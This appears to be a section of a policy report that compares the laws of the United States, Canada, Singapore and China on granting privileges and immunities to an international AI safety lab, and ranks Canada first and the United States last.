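### Comparing the four countries

The entries on buildings and speed each describe one case, and the stages differ, so the times do not form a league table.

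| Question | United States | Canada | Singapore | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 1945 act and a presidential order | 1991 act and a cabinet order | 1948 act and a presidential order | An agreement with each organisation |
| Who qualifies | Bodies the United States takes part in, and a few that Congress names | Bodies with at least two member states, with or without a treaty | Intergovernmental bodies that an order names | Bodies with which China concludes an agreement |
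| Legislature's role | Authorises participation, not the privileges | No vote on the order | No separate act | Standing Committee ratifies important treaties |
| Salaries of foreigners | Exempt | Exempt if the order or tax rules say so | Exempt if the order says so | Exempt if the agreement says so |
| Salaries of the host's citizens | Taxed | Exempt at UN agencies; otherwise normally taxed | Depends on the order | Depends on the agreement |
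| Help with buildings | Interest-free loan to the UN in 1948 | Most of the cost of ICAO's headquarters | A complex for Interpol | A tower for the New Development Bank |
| Example and time taken | IRENA: about four years from joining to designation | NATO climate centre: about two years from proposal to opening | AMRO: 16 months from signing its treaty to entry into force | Mediation organisation: less than five months from signing to opening |

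Canada ranks first on legal terms alone. Its act can give an AI safety lab the full set of UN privileges and immunities, including inviolable premises and the right to use codes, even before the lab has a treaty. The main weakness is the tax on Canadian staff, which the government could remove by changing its regulations.

Singapore is a close second to Canada. Its act permits similar protection, and AMRO's presence there shows that rival governments will accept the city as the seat of a body that judges their policies. Canada has the advantage for a lab that needs to open quickly, because its law expressly covers organisations without a treaty. If the founders already had a treaty and wanted staff who are citizens of the host country to be exempt from tax, Singapore might offer better terms, depending on the order made under its act.

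China ranks third because much of what it could offer would depend on an agreement that nobody has written yet. China could match Canada's terms in a single document, which the Standing Committee could ratify within months. A published headquarters agreement for WAICO with strong data protection would be a good reason to rank China higher.

The United States ranks last under its ordinary law. The 1945 act gives only limited immunity from suit, contains no general rule on premises, and lets a president withdraw everything it grants without notice. A founding treaty with full immunity, together with a headquarters agreement approved by Congress, would remedy most of these faults and could put the country level with Canada. The lab's protection would then depend on those two texts, and the founders would have to secure both before the first model arrived.
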